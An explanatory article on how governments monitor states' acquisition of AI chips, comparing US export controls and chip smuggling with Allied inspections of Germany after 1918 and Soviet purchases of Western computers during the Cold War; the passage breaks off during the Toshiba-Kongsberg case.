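# Monitoring how states acquire AI hardware after a conflict or during a standoff

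## What is being acquired and what monitoring has to find

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100, H200, B200 and B300 or the Ascend line from the Chinese company Huawei. Governments try to find out which states obtain these chips, and how many, because a large number of them can train models with military uses. They have most reason to do this after a war, when the victors or the United Nations want to keep a defeated state from rearming, and during a standoff, which is a lasting confrontation between states that are not openly at war.

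Monitoring of what states acquire began long before AI chips existed. Allied officers searched German factories after 1918, Western governments tried to keep advanced computers out of the Soviet Union, and UN inspectors spent years in Iraq. The same questions apply to AI hardware: how a state obtained the goods, what outsiders could see, when they saw it and what they did about it.

### Chips and clusters

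An AI model is a large set of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly by multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor quickly does a few calculations at a time, while an AI chip does many thousands at once, drawing on stacks of fast "high-bandwidth memory" beside the processor in the same package. US regulators grade chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip with half the capacity of an H100 counts as 0.5.

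One chip is of little use for building a leading model. Training a large model of 2024 might plausibly take 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, would need 10¹¹ seconds, or some 3,200 years. Ten thousand such chips that shared the work perfectly would need just under four months. One chip also has too little memory. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, plus the extra values that training keeps for each of them, can take up about 16 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing all this would take 200 of them.

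*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that a frontier AI lab needs thousands or even tens of thousands of chips. The largest clusters have grown since. But there is no sharp line below which a stock of chips is harmless, because a lab can use fewer or older chips if it accepts higher costs and a longer wait.

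Ten thousand chips must be installed and connected before they form a cluster. Technicians mount them in servers, usually eight to a server, along with ordinary processors and storage. The network matters almost as much as the processors, because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results during training and do no work while they wait for one another. When the US government restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, the chip's fast connections were part of the concern about supercomputers, according to Nellis and Freifeld's Reuters report, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so ten thousand chips can draw about 12.5 megawatts, roughly as much as ten thousand American homes. Nearly all of that turns into heat, and removing it with fans or pumped liquid uses more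 power.

A chip fits in a parcel, while a working cluster needs a building, a heavy power connection and a cooling plant. CNAS noted that the vast majority of controlled chips end up in large data centres. The hardware is therefore easier to hide in transit than in use, although a state could scatter it over many small sites and accept slower training.

### The US controls

American firms design most of the leading AI chips, so US law decides much of what other states can buy openly. An export control is a law that requires a government licence before certain goods go abroad or change hands there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls. On 7 October 2022, BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced limits on China's ability to buy or make certain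 high-end chips, adding to earlier policies and measures against particular companies. BIS reinforced these limits with rules released on 17 October 2023. According to a filing by NVIDIA (2025), the government told the company on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, and on 14 April that this requirement would last indefinitely. Since 15 January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have judged applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of starting from a presumption of denial.

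### Three routes and the traces they leave

A state can buy chips, make them, or get them through intermediaries. Licensed purchases leave the most complete records, many of which exist before the chips ship. An exporter that wants to sell H200s to China must give BIS the chip's performance and peak power use, and certify that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. It must also list remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and have an independent US laboratory test samples.

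Company accounts provide another record. NVIDIA reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, before the licence requirement took hold. It earned about $60 million from the H20 under licences the government granted that August, and by its annual report of February 2026 it had earned nothing under the H200 programme. Because the accounts are public, anyone could follow the rise and fall of that trade within months. There is less evidence of what happens to the chips after they reach the customer. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, describes the H200 conditions as difficult to audit or enforce once the chips are in China.

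Renting is a form of purchase in which the chips never enter the buyer's country. A company in China, for example, pays for time on machines in Malaysia and uses them over the internet. Rental shows up in trade data as chip imports too large for the host country's economy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. But chips smuggled onward would produce the same import figures, and only the data centre's customer records can distinguish the two.

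A November 2026 BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, far fewer than a frontier cluster contains.

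When a state makes its own chips, monitors have to track the inputs to production instead of the chips themselves. A chipmaker needs specialised machines and high-bandwidth memory. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how the United States extended its controls on both in December 2024. Outsiders can follow machine imports and factory construction, and they can take apart finished chips that reach the market. They cannot work out a factory's output from this evidence, because output depends on how many working chips the factory gets from each silicon wafer, and manufacturers keep that figure confidential.

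A state can also have its chip designs made abroad. If the foreign factory would refuse the real customer, a pass-through company can place the order in its own name. To the factory, this looks like ordinary business with a new client, so BIS now expects foreign chip factories to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their clients.

Intermediaries serve to separate the declared buyer from the real one. The result is diversion, the movement of controlled goods to an unauthorised person or place. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) collected evidence of this trade with China. Chip sellers had told journalists that they used shell companies overseas and relabelled freight as tea or toys. A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips, and Singapore had arrested three people over servers worth $390 million.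 The known cases are a poor sample of the whole because nearly all of them came to light when someone talked, advertised or was caught, which careful smugglers avoid.

### Inspection after a war, guesswork in a standoff

A defeated state, or one under UN sanctions, may have to admit inspectors. They normally start from a declaration, a list of what the state owns and where it keeps it. They visit the sites, count the equipment, compare serial numbers with purchase records, and search for anything undeclared. Because the state has to declare what it owns, hiding a server hall is a breach whatever the servers are used for. No defeated state has yet had to declare its AI chips, so any judgment of how well this would work has to rely on older cases involving other goods.

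In a standoff, states usually don't declare their AI hardware or give inspectors a right of entry. A rival that buys smuggled chips may not be breaking any promise, even though the exporter or middleman is breaking the exporting country's law. Outsiders have to rely on export controls, trade data and intelligence, including national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, intercepts and sensors, used without the other side's cooperation. If the host government allows it, they can also send officials on end-use checks to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are used as declared. BIS carried out about 1,000 of these checks in 2021, across all types of controlled goods. But in 2023 it had no reliable way of knowing where exported AI chips were supposed to be, so an inspector could count the chips in a data centre correctly and still not know whether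 any were missing. CNAS called this lack of location information a primary problem for enforcement.

The conditions on H200 sales provide a little of the access an inspector would have, even during a standoff. The Chinese customer has to screen its remote users and describe its physical security, and BIS may check the exporter's certifications by any method it sees fit. But the only real sanction is to withhold the next shipment, which matters little to a government that wants its companies to buy Chinese chips anyway. IST asks whether intelligence agencies are now better placed than licensing officials to make enforcement credible, and they may well be. However, their findings are often hard to use in public, because a government that shows its evidence may also reveal how it got it.

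### Noticing, measuring, understanding and responding

News of one smuggled shipment often quickly leads to claims about how much computing power a rival has and what it plans to do with it, but those claims need different evidence.

One arrest or one photograph of a crate can be enough to reveal an acquisition, but measuring how much a state has acquired is far harder. CNAS could only estimate, from the traces it had gathered, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024. The low end of that range might be enough to equip one lab, and the high end a whole industry. That difference matters for policy, because CNAS argued in a 2023 paper that limiting the flow to tens or hundreds of chips a year would significantly hinder Chinese labs.

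Purpose is harder still to determine, because the hardware looks the same whatever it is doing. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what people see in online shops and on social media, from its remote-access rule because it says they do not pose the same threat. But a data centre can switch from recommending videos to training a cyber-attack model without receiving any new hardware. Customer records, informants or direct access to the machines might show which it was doing, but satellite pictures would not. Governments therefore often act on what hardware could do. For example, the US government told NVIDIA that the restriction on the H20 addressed a risk that the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a Chinese supercomputer.

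Even complete knowledge of acquisitions does not guarantee a response. Smuggling investigations can take years, partly because of staff shortages, according to CNAS. It also estimated that chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years, so a chip that investigators trace after two years has already been used for much of its most valuable work. Funding is also short. CNAS put the whole BIS budget at $191 million in mid-2025, while a single order in one of the reported smuggling cases was worth $120 million.

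The available penalties also tend to fall on someone other than the state that has the chips. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements, and can bar individual foreign firms from receiving American goods. These measures don't recover the chips, whereas inspectors in a defeated country can sometimes have the equipment destroyed in front of them.

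### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agency reviews 1,000 large chip orders, of which 10 are diversions. Its screening method catches 80 per cent of the diversions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest orders. (The figures are invented; nobody knows the true rate of diversion.)

| | Diversions | Honest orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | about 50 | about 58 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 940 | about 942 |
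| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only about one in seven flagged orders (14 per cent) is a diversion, even though the method catches 80 per cent of diversions. Legitimate orders outnumber diversions by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many more false flags than correct ones. An official who hears the 80 per cent figure may easily mistake it for the chance that a flagged order is a diversion.

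Making the screen more sensitive would help little. If it caught all ten diversions but still flagged 5 per cent of honest orders, only 17 per cent of flags would be correct. Cutting the false flags from 5 per cent to 1 per cent instead would raise that share to 45 per cent. A second, equally accurate check based on independent evidence would make 72 per cent of the remaining flags correct, but it would miss one or two of the real diversions that the first had caught.

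The agency can also focus its screening on places where diversion is more common. If 100 of the 1,000 orders were diversions, 64 per cent of the orders flagged by the original screen would be real diversions. The same reasoning supports singling out particular countries, as BIS did in November 2026 when it required licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of a higher risk of diversion. This works as long as smugglers do not move to neighbouring countries.

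The table also counts orders, not chips. The two missed diversions could contain more hardware than the eight that were caught, so a high catch rate does not show how much a rival has obtained. A flag is enough to justify a phone call or a site visit. If a government responded to every flag with a public accusation or a supply cut-off, on these numbers it would punish an honest buyer six times out of seven.

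## Germany after 1918: inspection of a defeated state

Germany lost the First World War with its army still able to fight and the factories of the Ruhr, its main industrial region, intact. The Allies did not want to occupy the whole country, so they tried to disarm it by treaty and sent inspectors to check that it complied. The inspectors could enter any place in Germany at any time, and the German government had to pay for them. Germany rearmed anyway, and historians still disagree about whether the inspectors missed the evidence or their governments ignored it.

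### What the Allies banned

The Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 volunteers and abolished its General Staff, the officers who planned its wars. Germany could not have tanks, poison gas, submarines or an air force. It could not import or export arms, and only factories that the Allies approved could make the weapons it was still allowed. It had until 31 March 1920 to give up everything above the limits.

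Marshal Foch, the French commander of the Allied armies, also wanted to control German military spending. The Allies left this out of the treaty, as Tanner recounts in *From Versailles to Baghdad* (1992), and Germany invested heavily in military research. The treaty did not define "war material", so inspectors had to decide case by case whether items such as sporting rifles counted as weapons.

### Declarations, visits and destruction

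The Military Inter-Allied Commission of Control, headquartered in Berlin, made its first visits in September 1919. Its officers came from France, Britain, Italy, Belgium and Japan. The United States sent none, because the Senate had refused to ratify the treaty.

The German government had to declare where its weapons and arms factories were, and inspectors visited the sites to check. The German authorities then destroyed the surplus under Allied supervision. The Commission decided which factories could keep making arms, and oversaw the closure or conversion of the rest. Despite German protests, it permanently stationed eight officers in Essen, where the arms maker Krupp was based.

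Tanner puts the staff at about 400 officers and another 1,000 support personnel, while a review of Richard Shuster's *German Disarmament after World War I* (2006) gives a peak of more than 1,200 people in all. They carried out 33,381 inspections in 39½ months of active work, or about 28 a day. By the spring of 1922, according to New York Times figures that Tanner reproduces, Germany had destroyed:

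- 5,855,000 rifles and carbines
- 104,000 machine guns
- 35.7 million loaded shells and mines
- 13,383 aircraft

The rifles alone would have armed the permitted army 58 times over. The exact figures are less certain. Will's column *What arms inspections wrought* (2002) gives a total of 87,240 machine guns for the whole period, which is lower than the count for 1922, and cites no source.

Nobody knew how many weapons Germany had to begin with. The treaty came into force only in January 1920, and by then the German army had sent most of its men home and disposed of many weapons without any Allied officer present. An inspector who watched workers break up a hundred machine guns could not tell how many remained. BIS had a similar difficulty with exported AI chips in 2023.

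The German army also set up a liaison office, the Army Peace Commission, which dealt with the inspectors and obstructed them whenever it could. *Long Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) reports that the commission's commander was surprised the Allies allowed it to exist. Staff at many sites knew in advance that inspectors were coming. The inspectors also wasted time on rumours, including one about baby carriages that could be reassembled as machine guns.

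To get better information, the Commission paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of what they helped find, with a limit of 10,000 marks. It claimed to have received 20 million denunciations, which is hard to believe in a country of about 60 million people. But searches did uncover hidden weapons, such as 600 gun barrels behind secret walls at a factory in Saxony.

Threats worked at first. In 1921 the Allies warned that they would occupy the Ruhr unless Germany complied, and by that autumn Germany had met most of the terms. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations. Germans responded with passive resistance, and inspections stopped for almost two years. The Allies had used their strongest threat in a different dispute, which made disarmament harder to enforce.

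When inspections resumed, the Commission made more than 2,000 visits in five months and found that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases. That figure does not reflect how serious the remaining violations were, which included the survival of the General Staff, the training of irregular forces, and arms factories that had not fully converted to civilian work.

The Allies responded by keeping troops in part of the Rhineland past their scheduled departure. But relations were improving. Germany signed the Locarno treaties on European security in 1925 and joined the League of Nations in 1926. The Commission left on 31 January 1927. The League could still investigate in principle, but its experts had no right to inspect sites, and they too had left by 1930.

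### Ways round the ban

In 1922 German shipyards, including one owned by Krupp, founded a submarine design bureau in the Netherlands, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS). It designed boats for foreign navies, and its designs for Finland and Spain later served as models for the first submarines of Hitler's navy. German crews also trained abroad. The inspectors had no right to enter the Dutch office, where they would have found only drawings.

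The aircraft maker Anthony Fokker, a Dutchman who had supplied Germany during the war, smuggled 120 fighters and 400 engines into the Netherlands by train. Gordon recounts that Fokker left a few airframes for the inspectors to find so that they would not suspect he had removed the rest.

Soviet Russia offered far more space. It wanted German technology and, like Germany, to overturn the peace settlement. The aircraft company Junkers opened a factory near Moscow, and the two armies later ran a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school at Kazan and two sites for work on poison gas. *Sowing the Wind*, by the historian Ian Johnson in War on the Rocks, draws on Russian and German archives. It reports that nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived at Lipetsk at some point, and that all seven German aircraft makers sent prototypes there. German officers left the army on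 paper before training there, and some of the aircraft flew out disguised as mail planes.

The defence ministry paid for much of this by asking parliament for more money than it needed for items such as parts and labour, then moving the excess to secret programmes. General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army until 1926, also hid funds from the government. One chancellor had known about the Russian programme from the start, but later cabinets knew little until the defence minister briefed them in November 1926. A German minister could therefore give the Allies a false assurance in good faith. In 1928 the cabinet itself approved a secret five-year arms programme costing 350 million marks.

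Civilian industry gave Germany a legal way to prepare for rearmament. Germany opened a commercial flying school in 1922, and its state airline, Lufthansa, hired former military pilots. In 1926 the Allies agreed that German companies could build fast aircraft for air shows and speed records. The Heinkel He 111 later carried ten airline passengers, and anyone who looked inside before its conversion to a bomber would have seen a smoking lounge in the space intended for bombs.

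### How the secrets came out

The inspectors found weapons in Germany, but most of the known disclosures about the wider programme came from insiders, politicians and journalists. In 1926 the owner of Junkers, who had lost a lot of money in Russia, passed details of the programme to members of the German parliament. The *Manchester Guardian* published the story on 3 December, about four years after Junkers made its agreement with the Soviet government. The German government lost a vote of no confidence. The Soviet side confirmed the allegations, but the Allies did nothing, and the Commission left Germany less than two months later.

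The following year a Berlin newspaper looked into a film company's finances and uncovered a secret navy fund, which had also supported IvS. The scandal helped end the defence minister's career, but IvS continued its work.

On 12 March 1929 *Die Weltbühne*, a small left-wing weekly, published an article on German aviation by the aircraft designer Walter Kreiser. The last page and a half described links between the army and the aviation industry, including a special Lufthansa flight centre on the coast and a secret military department at an airfield near Berlin. The government risked further disclosures if it ignored the article, but by prosecuting the journalists it would in effect admit that the story was true.

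The government prosecuted Kreiser and the editor, Carl von Ossietzky. At a closed trial in November 1931, government witnesses testified that the information was accurate and should have stayed secret. The defence wanted to show that foreign governments already knew about the activities, but the court refused to hear any of the 19 defence witnesses. It sentenced both men to 18 months in prison. Kreiser fled to France, while Ossietzky served 227 days. A few years earlier, courts had also jailed pacifists for revealing arms caches, but Germans who reported hidden weapons could then earn a reward from the Commission, which was gone by the time of the trial.

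Diplomats had heard early on that the German and Soviet armies were working together. But Lord d'Abernon, the British ambassador in Berlin until 1926, and many politicians in London favoured a political settlement with Germany over strict enforcement of the disarmament terms.

### Estimating German strength from outside

After 1927 foreign governments had to rely mainly on spies, published information and military attachés, whose travel the Germans controlled. When Hitler took power in 1933, the British, French, Polish and Czech intelligence services urgently wanted more precise information about German rearmament, according to a New York Journal of Books review of *Spying on the Reich*.

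In 1931 Britain set up an Industrial Intelligence Centre, under Major Desmond Morton, to study how quickly foreign industries could produce arms. Because its staff could not count tanks or aircraft as they left German factories, they looked at imports of raw materials such as oil and iron ore, supplies of machine tools, and the size of factories and their workforces. This gave them a rough idea of how much Germany could produce, but not of how its steel was divided between uses such as tanks and trains.

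The Centre tended to assume that Germany had organised its whole economy for war, so it overestimated how efficiently German industry worked. It also expected shortages of raw materials to do serious damage in a long war. But it could not tell from peacetime trade figures which new suppliers Germany would find. In August 1939 Germany made a pact with the Soviet Union, which supplied it with raw materials in exchange for military technology.

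Gordon finds that officials accepted low estimates of the German air force for years and then, within months, accepted estimates that were far too high. The historian Wesley Wark, in *The Ultimate Enemy* (1985), describes a broad shift in British intelligence from complacency to exaggeration. Hitler announced the air force in March 1935, before it was ready, and his officials staged displays to make it look stronger. They repainted transport aircraft to look like new bombers and flew them alongside fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. They also gave the American aviator Charles Lindbergh a tour of their factories. He told Allied officials that Germany was too strong to challenge, and the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, took that assessment to the Munich conference in 1938.

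The published budget was also misleading, showing military spending of about 340 million marks in 1936, when the real total was over three billion. For years Britain lacked the information to see the threat clearly, and later to recognize that Germany was exaggerating its strength. Gordon thinks the inflated estimates may have made British leaders reluctant to use force.

### Did inspection fail, or did governments?

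Keiger (2006) argues that Germany was able to defy the inspectors because they had no independent intelligence, and he sees the same weakness in the UN inspections of Iraq in the 1990s. Plenty of evidence supports this view. The inspectors had no reliable starting count, their hosts often knew where they were going next, and they had no access to budgets or to sites abroad.

Johnson puts more weight on politics in his War on the Rocks article. He argues that the United States was indifferent, Britain was often sympathetic to Germany, and France could not act alone.

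Brigadier-General J. H. Morgan, a British officer who served on the Commission until 1923, blamed his own government. He claimed that the senior British officer in Berlin had reported that Germany was training 500,000 men, while the prime minister, David Lloyd George, kept assuring the public that Germany had stayed within the limit. Morgan also claimed that Britain and France had withdrawn the Commission, despite known violations, in return for the Locarno treaties. He is a valuable witness to the early years because he saw German obstruction at first hand. But he left more than three years before the Commission was withdrawn, and he had been arguing the same case for two decades by the time he published his book in 1945.

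One of the best-known pieces of evidence may also come from Morgan. Johnson quotes the Commission's final report of January 1927 as concluding that "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". Morgan used almost the same words in a 1933 letter to *The Times*, without saying that he was quoting the report. If the sentence was originally his, it was one former officer's opinion and not an official finding. It also fits poorly with the 95 per cent compliance that the Commission had found two years earlier.

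*Covert German rearmament, 1919-1939* (Whaley, 1984), written by a scholar of deception, divides the period into three phases by Germany's aim: first to evade the controls, then to rearm in secret, and finally to bluff. This division makes the history easier to follow, but it rests on hindsight. Gordon points out that an analyst in 1938 could not safely treat the phases separately, because the air force of that year originated in the evasions of the early 1920s.

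The evidence supports different explanations for different years. Up to 1922 the Commission found a great deal, and the Allies acted on it. By 1925 it had reported that the General Staff survived, and at the end of 1926 newspapers reported on the Russian programme. The Allies withdrew the inspectors anyway, so the main failure in those two years was political. After 1927 outsiders missed a great deal, partly because their governments had given up the right to inspect.

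That decision had some justification at the time. Germany was a democracy, and Britain hoped that a settlement would make it less hostile. The secret programmes had also produced few weapons. In the spring of 1931 the army had only ten tanks, all still in trials. Tanner calculates that even if Germany had called up every soldier it had illegally trained, it could not have matched the French army already in service. Shuster goes further, arguing that the inspectors destroyed Germany's ability to threaten Europe.

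However, the inspectors could not destroy what German engineers knew. The designs tested at Kazan led to the tanks that made up most of German production in the next war. Germany needed only a few prototypes to keep up with its rivals, and these were much easier to hide than an army. When Hitler decided to rearm on a large scale, companies already had designs to build from, and no inspector had entered their factories for six years.

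## The Soviet Union: buying Western computers during the Cold War

Western governments tried to control what reached Soviet computer factories by restricting sales of computers and chipmaking machines. No treaty let them inspect the factories, whereas the Treaty of Versailles had let the Allies inspect German arms works. The Soviet Union spent heavily to get the restricted equipment. In the 1970s a few American officials suspected a large secret effort to acquire it, but they had no proof until 1981, when a Soviet intelligence officer handed over documents describing it.

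### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. By 1987 it had 16 members, according to a presidential statement published by the Reagan Library (1987). They agreed on three secret lists of goods to keep from communist countries: nuclear items, weapons, and industrial products with military uses, such as powerful computers. A member that wanted to sell something on the lists generally had to ask the others for an exception, and any one could veto it.

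*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement. No treaty bound its members, and it could not punish a government that ignored its decisions. Each country licensed its own exporters and relied on its own customs officers. CoCom had a permanent staff of about a dozen, and until 1976 it had no computer system of its own.

In 1976 an American toolmaker applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because France was already supplying similar presses. CoCom still rejected the sale because France had never admitted to its own sales or asked for approval. European governments also had more trade at stake. Commerce with the communist bloc made up 1.7 per cent of American exports, but between 2 and 6 per cent of the larger European countries' trade.

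To stop buyers from passing goods on, the importing government could certify that the goods would not leave the country without its permission, and later confirm that they had arrived. These checks worked only if the declared buyer was the real one. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland, which were not members, became common transit routes.

In late 1973 President Nixon asked which computers the United States could prudently sell to communist countries. Weiss (1996), the official who ran the study, recalls in *Duping the Soviets* the reasoning that the Soviet Union, being short of foreign currency, would want the most powerful machines it could get, which were also the most useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. In March 1974 Nixon approved sales of somewhat faster computers than before, but banned the largest ones and restricted the sale of the technology for making them.

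### How a Soviet request became a purchase

Soviet weapons designers who wanted a Western machine or manual sent a request up through their ministry. The Military Industrial Commission (VPK), which brought together the heads of the main arms ministries, turned these requests into a shopping list. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a public report from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, reproduces some of its entries. An entry described the item and named the ministry that wanted it, a likely source and the agency assigned to get it. Some also set a priority and a spending limit.

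In the mid-1970s, for example, the radio ministry wanted technical documents on IBM's 370 series of large computers, and the VPK assigned the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, to get them. A later entry was for an American machine that tested memory chips. The VPK gave that task to both the KGB and the Ministry of Foreign Trade, and Soviet engineers copied the tester's design. The VPK reserved about half a billion roubles a year for such purchases in the late 1970s.

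The KGB had about 1,000 officers in its scientific branch, Directorate T, and nearly 300 of them worked abroad. The GRU, the military intelligence service, had about 1,500 officers abroad, all required to collect scientific information as part of their job. East European intelligence services helped, as did Soviet scientists and trade officials. The Soviet Union often bought things legally when it could. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how the State Committee for Science and Technology funded open purchases and called on the intelligence services if those failed.

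About 90 per cent of the documents that the VPK obtained each year were unclassified, and many came from public databases and conferences, so much of the collection did not require spies. Visitors also exploited the visa rules. Weiss recounts that senior figures from the Soviet computer industry obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island, then asked three days before they arrived to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the tour. This left the Defense Department no time to object.

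The VPK mostly wanted single samples to study and copy. A second programme, run by the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services, bought equipment in bulk for production lines. In one year in the early 1970s it illegally obtained 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 furnaces for treating silicon wafers. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment acquired over about a decade, some of them bought legally.

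### The VAX computers

Much of the bulk trade went through private dealers, who worked for a fee or commission. Richard Müller, a West German businessman, began supplying the Soviet bloc in the early 1970s. At one point he had more than 75 companies in six Western countries. He met his Soviet customers in Moscow. Between 1978 and 1983, he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

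In 1981 he was added to a government blacklist of high-technology customers. TIME reported that he still bought two VAX 11-780 computers from the West German subsidiary of their American maker, Digital Equipment Corporation, by ordering them through a company he controlled. Both machines later went missing. Because the blacklist worked by name, he could get around it by repeatedly setting up new companies. Pass-through companies exploit the same weakness in the AI chip trade today.

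Müller's best-known deal involved seven large VAX computers with related hardware and software. Companies he had set up in South Africa and West Germany bought the equipment in the United States, so on paper Digital was not selling to the Soviet Union. Digital delivered a cargo to South Africa, and the cargo then went by sea to northern Europe.

In late 1983 American officials told their West German colleagues that a Swedish container ship, the *Elgaren*, was carrying goods bound for the Soviet Union. They gave one day's notice, and the ship was due to spend only seven hours in Hamburg. TIME's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* reports that a judge refused a search warrant because the evidence was too thin. Three appeal judges overruled him while the ship was still in port, and the authorities seized a computer.

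More of the cargo had reached Helsingborg in Sweden, where police and customs officers watched four crates over a weekend in November, according to The Press' *Computer probe* (1983). The Swedish authorities stopped the shipment an hour before it was due to leave, as The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) reported. Sweden had no obligation to CoCom to do so. The two countries recovered much, but not all, of the equipment.

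American officials told reporters that the Swedish cargo was a complete missile-guiding system. Two years later, the Office of the Secretary of Defense said the Soviets were interested in VAX machines because engineers could design chips on them. A general-purpose computer could have served either purpose.

The Pentagon eventually swapped the VAXes seized in West Germany for an old IBM computer, which it used to track export licences. Tech Monitor quotes the sign that staff put up beside it: "This Center is dedicated to the KGB, which funded this project."

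The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet computer device siezed on return to US* reports that federal agents in California seized an image-processing computer that had reached the Soviet Union illegally through Britain. They were able to seize it because its new owners had sent it back to the manufacturer for an upgrade and repairs. The Los Angeles Times' *Businessman Fined for Smuggling High-Tech Systems* summarises court records from another case, which alleged that an American dealer labelled mainframe equipment as televisions and air conditioners, sent it through Switzerland, and had his own staff train Soviet engineers in Moscow.

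### The Farewell documents

Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in Directorate T, assessed the material its officers brought back. In 1981 he volunteered to work for French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. He photographed about 4,000 KGB documents, including lists of what the Soviet Union wanted and what it had already obtained, and the names of more than 200 officers working in the West.

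President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vladimir Vetrov, France's source in the KGB, in July 1981. Until then, Weiss writes, American intelligence had hardly looked into how the Soviets acquired Western technology. When Weiss and a few colleagues asked for help in the 1970s, other officials replied that they had no sources and no evidence of a grand design. The KGB's Directorate T had by then been at work for most of a decade.

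The documents led Western governments to expel or expose about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. The CIA also used the shopping lists to supply faulty goods, including chips that ended up in Soviet military equipment. Weiss, who proposed the operation, calls it a great success that the Soviet side never detected. He had an interest in judging it favorably, and an undetected operation leaves few independent traces to check. Vetrov was already in prison when most of this happened, for stabbing a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park. Investigators then discovered his spying, and the Soviet Union executed him in 1983.

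In September 1985 the Defense Department published its white paper, with figures from inside the Soviet system. Between 1976 and 1980, it reported, the VPK programme had:

- fully met more than 3,500 requests
- collected over 30,000 pieces of equipment
- collected over 400,000 technical documents
- saved about 1.4 billion roubles in research costs

It added that Western technology was helping more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year by the early 1980s.

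### How far to trust the figures

The white paper did not name its source, saying only that the United States and its allies had obtained the information directly. Its details closely resemble what Vetrov supplied, so his documents were probably the source of much of it. The paper did not name its authors either, but Robert M. Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told the recipient of a covering note that the graphics and style might look familiar. The note is now filed as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*.

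The figures for items received are the most believable. Soviet officials compiled them for their own superiors, and outsiders could see some of the results. The Soviet KR580IK80A processor was a modified copy of Intel's 8080A, and its part number followed the original. The Ryad series copied the design of IBM's large computers.

The claims about benefits are weaker. The ministries that asked for Western goods also judged how useful they had been, and could expect more money if they reported large savings. The Office of the Secretary of Defense admitted that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but still called these estimates conservative. The benefits also varied widely among the 5,000 projects. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Western technology cut out or shortened a stage of research in 27 per cent of them. In 66 per cent it raised the "technical level", a term that could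 cover large or small improvements.

The programme may have cost the Soviet Union far more than American officials implied when they described the result as a Western subsidy to the Soviet military. The VPK reserved about half a billion roubles a year for purchases, which would come to 2.5 billion over five years, well above the 1.4 billion it claimed to have saved. However, it probably did not spend the whole sum, and the savings figure covered only some of the acquisitions.

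The sources also differ on how often collectors succeeded. Weiss says that the KGB's scientific officers met two-thirds to three-quarters of their requests, while the white paper says that all the collectors together met about one-third each year, at least in part. Both could be right, because collectors who filled a third of the outstanding requests each year and kept trying for the rest would have filled about 70 per cent after three years.

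The sources are harder to reconcile on what happened after 1981. Weiss writes that the expulsions destroyed the core of Soviet technology collection, which never recovered. The white paper, published two years after Vetrov's death, expected the VPK to meet more than 5,000 requests in the 1981–85 plan, well above the total for the previous five years. The US government, which published it, wanted tighter controls and had reason to stress the continuing threat. But Müller's VAX shipment also came after Vetrov's disclosures, and the expulsions did much less damage to private dealers than to spies.

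### The Toshiba and Kongsberg machine tools

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four huge milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied the computers to control them. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, which let them cut smoother and quieter submarine propellers. CoCom banned the sale of machines with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine therefore told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had two axes and would go to a civilian site in Leningrad, and the ministry approved the export.

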